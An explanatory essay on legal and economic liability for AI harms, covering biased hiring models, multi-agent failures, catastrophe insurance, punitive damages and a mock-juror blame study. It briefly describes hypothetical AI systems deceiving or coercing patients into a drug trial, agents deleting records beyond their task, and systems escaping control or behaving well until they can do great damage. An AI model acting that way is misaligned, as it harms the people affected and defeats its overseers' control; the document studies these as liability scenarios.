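Suppose 500 employers buy recruitment software from one vendor. The software scores applicants with a general-purpose model, which gives people from one ethnic group lower scores than other applicants with the same qualifications. Over a year, 10,000 people from that group apply, and they get 250 jobs. They would have got 400 if the model had scored them equally.

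These claimants have a much easier case than the hospitals. Legislatures created a right that covers lost wages, so the limit on purely economic loss doesn't apply. American employment law also doesn't always require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Applicants can show that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes their group, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination.

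Comparing the scores of matched applicants largely avoids the problem of the opaque model, because nobody has to explain why it produced a score. Researchers have studied loans in much the same way. Hilbert cites an estimate that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid $765 million a year in extra interest. The data on applicants are hard to get, because only the employers and the vendor can see the pattern in the scores.

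Damages are also hard to calculate. The bias kept 150 people in the group from being hired, but nobody can say which 150. American courts have sometimes handled this by dividing the lost pay among everyone affected. If each job was worth $40,000 in lost wages, the total is $6 million, or $600 per applicant. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $600, so the case depends on a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of all.

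The applicants then have to choose defendants. Each employer is responsible for its own hiring, which could mean 500 separate cases about one flaw. Suing the vendor is more convenient. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let an applicant argue that a vendor of screening software had acted as the employers' agent and was therefore subject to discrimination law. The 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to continue, although Hilbert presents the case as a finding of liability.

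The model's developer is the hardest party to hold liable, even though the flaw began with it. Hilbert acknowledges that agency law may not extend to the company whose training choices shaped the system. The developer made no hiring decisions and may not have known that anyone would use its model for hiring. Unless the vendor's contract lets it recover from the developer, the employers and the vendor will bear the cost, and the developer will have less reason to fix the model for everyone else.

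Violations of fundamental rights follow a similar pattern where a statute gives each person a claim, as data protection law does in Europe. Government surveillance is harder to challenge. An American who sues in federal court must show that the government was probably watching them, and secrecy may make that impossible to prove.

### Harm caused by several companies' agents

In both examples so far, the harm came through one model, but agents from different companies increasingly work together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of a "problem of many hands" that makes it hard to trace who is accountable. They describe four agents preparing a financial report. One divides up the work and writes the final summary, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses the trend.

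If each agent belongs to a different company and the report leads a pension fund to lose $20 million, the loss could have happened in at least three ways, which the law treats differently.

If the third agent misread a loss as a profit because its developer had ignored a known fault, the case is fairly ordinary. The fund can use the logs to trace where the error began and can blame the developer, provided the developer owed it a duty. If two companies were careless and nobody can separate their contributions to the harm, the fund can rely on joint and several liability.

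The third possibility is that every agent worked as its maker intended. For example, the extracting agent marked a figure as uncertain, and the analysing agent dropped the mark because its input format had no place for it. Neither company broke a rule or fell below any accepted standard. The injured party then has no obvious defendant to sue for negligence and no clear malfunction on which to base a strict liability claim.

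A court's best option may be to look to the company that connected the agents. That company chose the combination, could have tested it, and probably has a contract with the pension fund, which would remove the problem of purely economic loss. This works when one business assembled the system, but not when agents find and hire one another in an open market, which Tomašev and colleagues consider plausible. They propose controlled markets in which designers limit what agents can do and keep records that auditors can check. Such records would help a court establish what happened, but not decide who should pay when nobody was careless.

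Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste, where each contributor is liable for its share of the cleanup unless it can show otherwise. Victims would then not have to work out how each agent in the system contributed to the harm, but someone would still have to decide how large each share is. Waste can be measured by volume and toxicity, but there is no comparable measure of an agent's contribution to a bad decision.

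### A decline in trust in news

Suppose that, over five years, machine-written articles fill search results and social media, some with invented quotations. The share of adults who trust the news falls from 40% to 25%. Newspapers lose subscribers, and fewer people believe official warnings during a flood.

Uuk and colleagues cite research on how fake content can reduce trust "without directly harming any one person". A reader who wants to sue over this has no injury to show. American federal courts require claimants to show a concrete loss of their own, a rule called standing, and leave grievances that everyone shares to politics.

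A newspaper that loses readers to a competitor suffers a purely economic loss, and losing readers this way is not a legal wrong. If an article defames someone, that person can sue, but the damages would cover the harm to their reputation, not the harm to everybody's confidence in what they read.

Causation would be at least as difficult. Several developers' models wrote the articles, thousands of people published them, and platforms promoted them. Politicians and the newspapers' own mistakes probably also reduced trust. The market-share rule from the DES cases wouldn't help, because it divides responsibility for a known injury among manufacturers of the same product, and here even the total effect of AI is uncertain. Most of the articles were also lawful, and a judge who doubted that a companion chatbot's words are speech might still consider a news article speech.

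The case would probably end at the first hearing, but the harm would remain. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) describes how Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT because many were wrong and the forum couldn't check them all. It then had to enforce the ban itself. Kolt argues that diffuse harms like this one are externalities, which market forces are unlikely to correct.

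Lawsuits over the other diffuse harms face similar obstacles. An accountant who loses her job to a cheaper AI system has suffered a serious and measurable loss, but she can't recover damages for losses caused by fair competition. Concentrated power is unlawful only if a company gains or keeps it by forbidden means, in which case competition authorities and injured rivals can act. A decline in friendships across a generation doesn't give anyone grounds to sue.

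### Lawsuits on behalf of the public

Public officials can sometimes sue where individuals can't, because they don't have to show a personal loss. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, with many claims that echo earlier ones against Meta. These suits usually depend on a specific statute, such as a ban on deceiving consumers. An official could use that ban against a developer that lied about its model's accuracy, but not against a developer that sold its model honestly, even if other people used it to flood the internet with the model's output.

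Public nuisance is a broader claim that covers unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as clean water. American governments have used it against makers of opioids and lead paint. In January 2026 a California appeals court declined to step in at an early stage of a nuisance case against PepsiCo. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the claim, describes it in *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc* as resting on the mere production and sale of a lawful product. The court did not approve the theory by declining to step in. A city suing a developer over damage to trust in news would have to persuade a court that the public has a right to reliable information, and then say what the developer should pay to restore it.

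The four advocacy groups that sued in November want to prevent harm by having a California court stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Unfair Competition Law generally lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, so the groups will have to show that they themselves suffered such a loss, either from a disaster that hasn't happened or from incidents that mostly affected other people. Lawyers were already sceptical of such suits in September, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* Even a complete victory would not settle who should bear the cost of harm, because the law provides for court orders and the return of money but not for damages.

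### Governance failures and harms to non-humans

When a regulator fails, the victims are the people harmed by whatever it failed to prevent, and the other rows of the table cover their losses. They can rarely sue the regulator instead, because governments have broad protection from liability for decisions about what to regulate and how strictly. Under a limited exception in EU law, a member state may have to compensate people harmed by its serious breach of that law. Failing to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive on time could count as such a breach, but people would have to show that the delay deprived them of a claim.

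Animals can't bring claims for damages. The law treats a farmer's cattle as property, so the farmer can sue if a faulty AI system poisons them, but the award reflects their value to the farmer, not their suffering. Wild animals usually have no owner who could sue. An AI system that could suffer would be in a similar position to the cattle, except that its owner would often be the company causing the suffering.

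## What economic models say about who should pay

Legislators can change rules that give victims no claim or give companies little reason to be careful. Economists compare rules mainly by the behaviour they encourage. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard theory, in which the best rule minimises the combined cost of precautions and of the accidents that still happen. The theory leaves fairness aside, and Shavell's original article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), expressly ignored how the costs were distributed. A rule can therefore be efficient by this measure and still leave an injured person without compensation.

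### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In the simplest version of the theory, the loss falls on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose the developer of the bank's model could remove the deletion flaw for $5 million, or each business using the model could add a human approval step for $10,000. If 3,000 businesses use the model, the approval steps would cost $30 million in total, so the developer should fix the flaw. If only 100 do, the steps would cost $1 million, so the businesses should add them.

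Commentators disagree about who the least-cost avoider usually is. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several economic and legal analyses that favour the developer, especially when the model is highly autonomous or the developer knows much more about it than the deployer does. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, favoured the customer in its analysis of a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for customers' violations of securities law. It argued that a brokerage firm already has a compliance department, and that even an amateur investor can get legal advice on one known trade for less than it would cost a developer to guard against every possible violation.

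Both views can be right. A developer is better placed to prevent harm when every user inherits the same flaw, and a user is better placed when the danger depends on rules or facts particular to one use. In cases of misuse, the person who could most easily prevent the harm may be beyond the law's reach. The gang in the ransomware example could have avoided the harm at no cost, but liability has no effect on criminals nobody can find. It is therefore more useful to compare the parties a court can reach, such as the developer and the hospitals.

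Shavell points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Often both should take precautions. For example, retraining might remove most of the wrongful deletions, and a human check might catch half of the rest.

### Care and the amount of risky activity

Negligence and strict liability can lead to the same precautions. Suppose a developer is deciding how much to spend on testing a model that might cause $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 million multiplied by the probability that the harm occurs.

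| Spending on tests | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| $6 million | 3% | $3 million | $9 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both testing and any harm, so it spends $2 million on testing, which minimizes the total. Under negligence, a well-informed court would treat this as reasonable care. A developer that spent that much would owe no damages, while one that spent nothing could expect to pay $10 million, so it would again spend $2 million.

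Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on testing, and its release would still cause $4 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm because the developer was careful. If the release earns $5 million before testing costs, the developer will go ahead and keep $3 million, even though the release costs society $6 million. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the harm and would lose $1 million, so it would not go ahead. Courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether the activity was worth doing. Weil observes that they consider whether a driver was speeding but ignore whether the trip justified the risk to other people.

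Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, the court must also work out what the developer should have done and what the developer did. If a court can't observe some precaution, such as how seriously engineers took a strange test result, the negligence standard will leave it out. Shavell (2024) treats this as one of the two main reasons to prefer strict liability, the other being its effect on activity. He finds that only the United States limits strict liability to uncommon activities, which exempts many dangerous but common ones. That limit may hinder claims about everyday uses of AI, but it is less of a problem for Weil's proposal, because very few companies train frontier models.

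Negligence has an advantage over fixed shares of liability when two companies can both take precautions. Suppose a bank always pays 60% of a $10 million loss and an AI developer pays 40%, regardless of fault. A precaution that cost the bank $70,000 and cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, but the bank's share by only $60,000, so the bank would skip it. Under negligence, a bank that skipped a required precaution would owe the full $10 million if the developer had been careful. This works only if courts set sensible standards for both companies, which is difficult when the technology is new.

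Liability, whether strict or based on negligence, matters most for bystanders. A bank that knows a model is risky can demand a discount or buy another one, so the developer has a commercial reason to improve it. A landlord who doesn't receive rent because the bank's model failed has no such influence. Lawsuits can give the developer a reason to protect bystanders too, but they are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Strict liability would probably bring more claims than negligence but make each one cheaper to settle, so it isn't clear which rule costs more to run.

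### When a person can check the AI's work

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines whether the developer or the user should bear the cost. In its model, a professional such as a doctor consults an AI system before choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient. The doctor can pay to check whether the advice rests on invented information, and the check catches some errors. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but doctors can't see how much it has spent.

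If the doctor is liable, she makes the right decisions about when to check the AI's advice and when to operate, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the doctor may follow the advice without checking it because the developer will pay the damages.

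A doctor with a reputation to protect behaves less predictably. Since the developer will pay the damages, she may consider risky treatments she would otherwise have ruled out, and then check the AI system's advice more often than is worthwhile. In other cases, she avoids the system because she knows she won't bother to check its advice.

De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can produce the better overall result only if it makes the user check and the check is worth its cost. The illustrative values in their paper imply that a liable doctor would ignore a system whose advice rests on sound information less than about 14% of the time, check one whose advice does so 14% to 89% of the time, and trust a more reliable one without checking. User liability would be the better rule from 14% up to about 65%, above which the developer's investment would be worth more than the doctor's checks.

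The percentages come from invented numbers, but the order implies that the case for making users liable gets weaker as AI models improve. The case would get stronger if independent tests showed customers how reliable each AI model was, because a developer could then charge more for a better one. In the economic model, if users can see how reliable the AI is and bear the full cost of harm, the developer has all the incentive it needs to make it reliable.

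One compromise is to hold the doctor liable unless she checked, and the developer liable if she did. This keeps both of them careful in some cases, but the court must be able to verify the check, and doctors might do pointless checks to protect themselves legally. Another compromise is to make the manufacturer cover whatever the user can't pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who found that this may be desirable.

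The bank's agent fits neither rule perfectly. It may delete records far faster than anyone could review them, which is a reason to hold the developer liable for its errors. But the bank chose to let it delete records and could easily have withheld that permission.

### Harms larger than the company

These results assume that whoever is liable can pay. A company that can't pay the damages it owes is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a larger award has no effect on it.

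Suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected harm of $1 billion. A precaution that costs $300 million would halve the chance, saving $500 million in expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the developer is worth $20 billion and can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the developer's expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it.

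A developer would have to be worth at least $60 billion for the precaution to pay under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence, because a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing and so avoids its entire expected loss. That loss is only $200 million for a company worth $20 billion, which is too little to justify the precaution, but it would be large enough for a company worth $30 billion. Companies worth between $30 billion and $60 billion would therefore not take the precaution under strict liability but would under negligence, provided the courts know that reasonable care required it.

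Some developers are worth far more than $60 billion on the stock market, but a disaster could destroy much of that value before any victim collected damages. The harm could also be much larger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no company could pay.

A judgment-proof developer is also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the $20 billion company bought $100 billion of cover, most of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

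Four proposals try to restore the incentive. The table applies them to the same $300 million precaution.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Would the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $100 million | No |
| Negligence | $200 million | No |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $500 million | Yes, if juries estimate the risk well and it can pay the award |
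| Shared residual liability | $100 million, plus $400 million for its competitors | Only if the competitors insist |
| Strict liability with full insurance | $500 million, or nothing if the insurer can't see the precaution | Only if the insurer can see it |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | $500 million, or nothing if the government can't see the precaution | Only if the government can see it |

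### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, one of his posts on the proposal, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Their injuries are small compared with the harm a deceptive system might do elsewhere. Weil would have the court order the developer to compensate them and to pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

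If the $100 billion catastrophe would leave no working court in which to sue, none of the $1 billion of expected harm can be compensated. If there is also a 5% chance of a lesser incident that victims can sue over, the punitive award for that incident should be $1 billion divided by 5%, or $20 billion. The developer then expects to pay 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. If the precaution halves the risk of catastrophe, the developer's expected payment falls to $500 million.

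Weil's full formula divides the sum among claimants:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is all the compensation the developer could have expected to owe. If the sick patients as a group lost $10 million and there was a 5% chance of this happening, CT is $500,000, the group's CP/CT is 20, and the total award is again $20 billion. Weil suggests that estimating CT mostly means adding up the harm the system has actually done. This would undermine the proposal, because CT would become $10 million and the total award only $1 billion. With a 5% chance of owing that award, the developer would expect to pay $50 million.

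The last part of the formula measures how closely the risk of the claimant's injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries victims can sue over. This part responds to the objection that a developer might prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and says the formula should therefore give the connection heavy weight.

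Someone has to estimate these quantities, and small errors matter. Weil uses the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a jury valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the expected harm would be $80 billion. With a chance of one in ten million, it would be $8 billion. Weil expects tests of dangerous capabilities to narrow the range, and he would accept any estimate that a reasonable person could have made before the release.

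In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could do this well. He raises four objections: the awards would be unprecedented and might violate constitutional due process, suitable lesser incidents may be hard to find, estimates would vary widely between courts, and developers might hire better lawyers instead of improving safety. The last two are related, because a developer that can't predict how a precaution will change the award has less reason to take it.

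The proposal also depends on frequent near misses. In the example, they are five times as likely as the catastrophe, and the $20 billion award takes everything the developer has. If they were only as likely as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges this limit, calculating that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten, they probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks. If a system behaved well until it could do great damage, courts would have no near misses for which to award damages.

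The earlier objection that strict liability might lead developers to withhold useful products applies here too. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for those risks. But a model could bring society $3 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm while earning its developer only $800 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would cancel the model, and society would lose a net gain of $2 billion. Trout gives such wider benefits as a reason to keep liability affordable. A subsidy would be a better solution, because reducing liability makes the victims pay for everyone else's benefits and gives the largest reductions to the most dangerous models.

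Weil's proposal fits event harm, particularly loss of control, where a small failure can reveal a larger danger. An older and less controversial use of the same arithmetic fits mass individual harm. Shavell recommends setting the award at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay for it. In the hiring example, the biased model cost applicants $6 million in wages. If companies pay for only one in four such cases, because most applicants never learn of the bias, the award should be $24 million.

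### Making competitors cover the shortfall

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. In the $100 billion disaster, the developer would lose its $20 billion, and its competitors would divide the remaining $80 billion according to how risky each is. Friedman bases this proposal on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of an insolvent competitor. The American nuclear power industry has a similar arrangement, collectively covering about $13 billion of losses above the first $500 million, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

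Victims would receive more, but the effect on safety is indirect. The precaution would still save the developer only $100 million, but it would also save its competitors $400 million by halving the 1% chance that they face an $80 billion bill. Together the companies would save $500 million from a precaution that costs $300 million, so the competitors have a reason to demand it or even help pay for it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. But they would first have to find out what the developer is doing, and it has strong commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

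One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer exhaust its own resources before anyone else pays. He also points out that judgment-proof companies, which can't pay all the damages they owe, already leave the excess to their victims. Competitors are in a better position to object than victims are.

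Trout's method for setting the shares is less convincing. It would estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that spent $300 million on safety would owe the same share as before. Trout makes the same complaint about the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government protection. Those fees depended on a plant's power output, so they gave its operator no reason to run it more carefully.

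Companies that meet to discuss safety could also collude to raise prices or keep a new competitor out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its damage to competition. To remove doubt, he suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law. A narrow exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would carry less risk of collusion than one that also let companies coordinate their release dates.

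The proposal suits event harm that is too large for one developer to pay for but not too large for the industry. It doesn't help victims of diffuse harm, because someone must first win a case against the responsible developer. It would also work badly if several developers' models failed together, because the companies meant to cover the shortfall would have their own victims to compensate. The evidence on shared errors suggests this might happen.

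### Strict, exclusive and insured liability

Trout's proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for them, so victims would claim from the developer and not from the deployer. This liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

If the limit is at least $100 billion, a fair premium in the example is $1 billion, or $500 million if the developer takes the precaution. The precaution therefore saves the developer $500 million in premiums, more than its $300 million cost. A judgment-proof company can afford the premium even though it could not afford the damages. Trout adds that competition may favour developers who underestimate the danger, because they spend less on avoiding it. A premium makes these developers pay according to the insurer's estimate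 of the risk rather than their own.

All this depends on the insurer noticing the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays at $1 billion whether or not the developer takes the precaution, so taking it saves the developer nothing, compared with $100 million without insurance. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can reduce care for this reason. Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to inspect developers and study how disasters might happen, but whether insurers reduce risk in practice has to be judged from their record.

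Weil objects to the limit on liability, arguing that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Shavell's theory supports this objection, since a developer that never pays for the worst outcomes will take too little care. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a cap set well above the developer's wealth and backed by insurance makes the developer pay more. He also thinks that raising the cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. That may be true, but less development is the right result if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits.

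The case for holding users liable is strongest against exclusivity, under which only the developer would be liable. A hospital that owed nothing for a catastrophic failure would have one less reason to check its AI system, and in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, such checks can be worth more than extra investment by the developer. Trout replies that users have less control over highly autonomous systems, which are his concern. The developer could also require users to take precautions in its contracts. These answers seem adequate for an AI system that escapes everyone's control, but less so for a bank that gives an agent reckless permissions.

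The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the Cato Institute, objects to making developers pay for everything. He thinks full liability for all the consequences of their models' output would probably bankrupt AI providers. Trout's proposal avoids much of this problem by limiting liability to catastrophic events and capping the amount, but it creates a new dispute over which events count as catastrophic. Tran expects disagreement about which AI incidents should qualify for insurance, and a company facing strict liability would have good reason to argue that its disaster fell just below the threshold.

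Trout's rules suit events that cause very large but still insurable harm. They would not help the rejected job applicants, whose individual injuries are small and don't come from a catastrophe.

### Taxes on harms no one can sue over

A government can collect a tax on expected harm without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Shavell gives the example of pollution with a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for that harm, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. The disadvantage is that the government must estimate the harm in advance, whereas a court can measure it afterwards.

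Trout suggests a version of this for catastrophes too large to insure. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and experts would estimate the risk in a regular survey. Respondents would be rewarded for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, which encourages honesty if most others are honest. Developers would take part but have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

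Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. His example question is how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a certain amount of computing power. A fee based on the answer would not reward a developer for being more careful than a competitor that uses the same amount, so the survey would need questions about individual companies. The Delphi panel's wide disagreements also suggest that the fee could be far too high or too low.

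*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three purposes for taxing activity that causes diffuse harm: to discourage the activity, to compensate the people it harms, and to fund oversight. Data centres are the easiest case because meters already record their electricity and water use. A tax on electricity use encourages efficient computing, while a tax on the capacity a data centre reserves encourages accurate forecasts of demand. Accurate forecasts matter because utilities may pass the cost of unused capacity on to households.

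Unemployment is harder to fit into the theory. Most economists don't count a worker's loss from fair competition as a cost to be taxed, because customers gain from lower prices. Faivre and Cen cite a recent argument that mass layoffs reduce spending at other businesses, a loss employers ignore when they automate. The case for redistribution doesn't depend on that argument. A tax on AI profits could pay for an accountant's retraining without anyone having to prove which developer's model led to her layoff.

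Regulators cannot meter a decline in trust in news. A tax on every word a model produced would charge a maths tutor at the same rate as a propagandist, and nobody knows how much harm an average article does. A broader tax could fund journalism or monitoring, but it would give developers little reason to make their models more truthful.

Taxes have practical problems too. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, that the cost may fall on someone other than the intended payer, and that innovation may suffer. They also find it hard to define which activities count as AI. But tax authorities already have auditors and the power to collect, and the US Congress can often pass tax laws with a simple majority in the Senate, where other bills would need 60 votes.

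Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes are a suitable way to address discrimination or loss of privacy. A company could pay a tax on biased hiring and continue the practice, and the applicants it rejected would still need a court to order it to stop.

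## How mock jurors divide blame for harm involving AI

Most of these economic arguments assume that courts can tell how careless each party was. In American cases that reach trial, jurors usually decide this by giving each party a percentage of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system played a part in the harm.

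### Four lawsuits, each judged three times

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were better educated than most juries. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits, in all of which the victim had lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan clones an influencer's voice and posts the recordings on a forum. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that kidnappers have her, and he pays without phoning her.
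- **Weight-loss plan:** a man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the plan's warning to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers. The author loses his book deal.
- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes the files of a shop on the same server. The shop owner had ignored advice to make backups.

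The data loss case resembles the deletion of the bank's records, with the restaurant owner in the bank's position. In every case, one company both developed and deployed the AI system, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle that division by contract.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, so they had to divide it again among the other three. Before dividing it a third time, they learned the rules for converting fault into payments, and a calculator showed them what each defendant could owe.

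### Where the AI system's share goes

About 36% of participants (95% confidence interval 29.5–42.6%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data loss cases, where the system itself had done damage. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for the data loss because it hadn't checked with anyone before deleting the data. People who thought AI systems could plan or feel pain were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

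Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for what happens when the AI system's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the company. Three participants started from the same percentages in the manuscript case and revised them differently:

| | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| No leakage | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
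| Absolute leakage only | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Absolute and proportional leakage | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure rests on the assumption that the company should take over the AI system's whole share. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The proportional measure depends only on whether the shares of the company, the user and the victim stayed in the same ratio. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

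The 73% figure depends on the view that an AI company should answer for its system. Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to that view, but they offer an analogy with employees. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two together. Under the same approach, an AI company would take on the 15% of the fault assigned to its system.

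The 27% figure doesn't depend on that view, but it comes from only 26 answers. There was no comparison group that revised its answers with the AI system still on the list, so some of these participants may simply have changed their minds. A real verdict form would never list the AI system, and jurors who start with three parties might divide the fault differently from people who have just had to remove a fourth.

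### How one point of fault can erase an award

A liability cliff is a threshold at which a small change in fault causes a large change in what a victim can recover. Some American states bar recovery by any victim who bears at least 50% of the fault. With a $100,000 loss, a victim at 49% can recover $51,000 and a victim at 50% gets nothing. A few states bar recovery by a victim who bears any fault, so even a victim at 1% gets nothing.

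Reassigning the AI system's share of the blame can prevent a victim from recovering damages. Suppose a juror blames the shop owner 45%, the AI company 25%, the restaurant owner 10% and the AI system 20%. If the company takes on the system's share, the shop owner recovers $55,000. If the juror instead scales up everyone's share in proportion, the shop owner's rises to 56%, and he recovers nothing under the 50% bar, even though no blame has leaked by the proportional measure. The example is plausible because participants gave the shop owner 41% of the fault on average after the AI system had dropped out.

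Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people who know that a rule has a threshold adjust their findings to help the victim. In the final round, about two-thirds of participants learned one of four rules with a threshold, and the rest learned only rules without one. The table shows how much each rule raised the share of answers on the side of the threshold that favours the victim.

| Rule | Threshold | Estimated effect, in percentage points (95% interval) |
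|---|---|---|
| Any fault by the victim bars recovery | Victim at 1% | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Half the fault bars recovery | Victim at 50% | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability | Company at 1% | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Joint and several liability for a majority share | Company at 51% | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero on its own, but together they come to 3.9 points (0.3 to 7.6), which suggests a small real effect. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

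Participants who crossed the threshold seldom admitted why. One cut the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, called this "a small adjustment" and repeated the reasons given for 50%. Another raised the AI company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had led the editor to think the data would be safe, although this wasn't stated in the case.

The intervals are wide enough to allow for a larger effect, and there is some evidence of one from real trials. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so would bar the victim from recovering damages. The study compared states, so other differences between them may explain the result.

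### The proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose that joint and several liability should apply whenever two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided between them. Suppose damages are $100,000 and a jury shifts 15 points of fault from the AI company to an editor who has no money. That shift costs the author $15,000 under proportionate shares but nothing under the proposed rule, because he can collect the editor's share from the company.

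The experiment provides some evidence against the worry that jurors would invent a little fault to reach a rich company's money. Participants who were told about ordinary joint and several liability had initially assigned the company no fault in 58 of 68 answers. After learning the rule, they raised the company's share in only two of those 58, both times to 10%. However, nobody told them whether the user could pay. Real jurors usually wouldn't be told either, but they might guess.

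The proposal has precedents in environmental law. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate shares but make an exception for certain kinds of pollution, such as spills of hazardous substances. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage. This is a weaker precedent because it covers businesses that supply a product, not a careless user.

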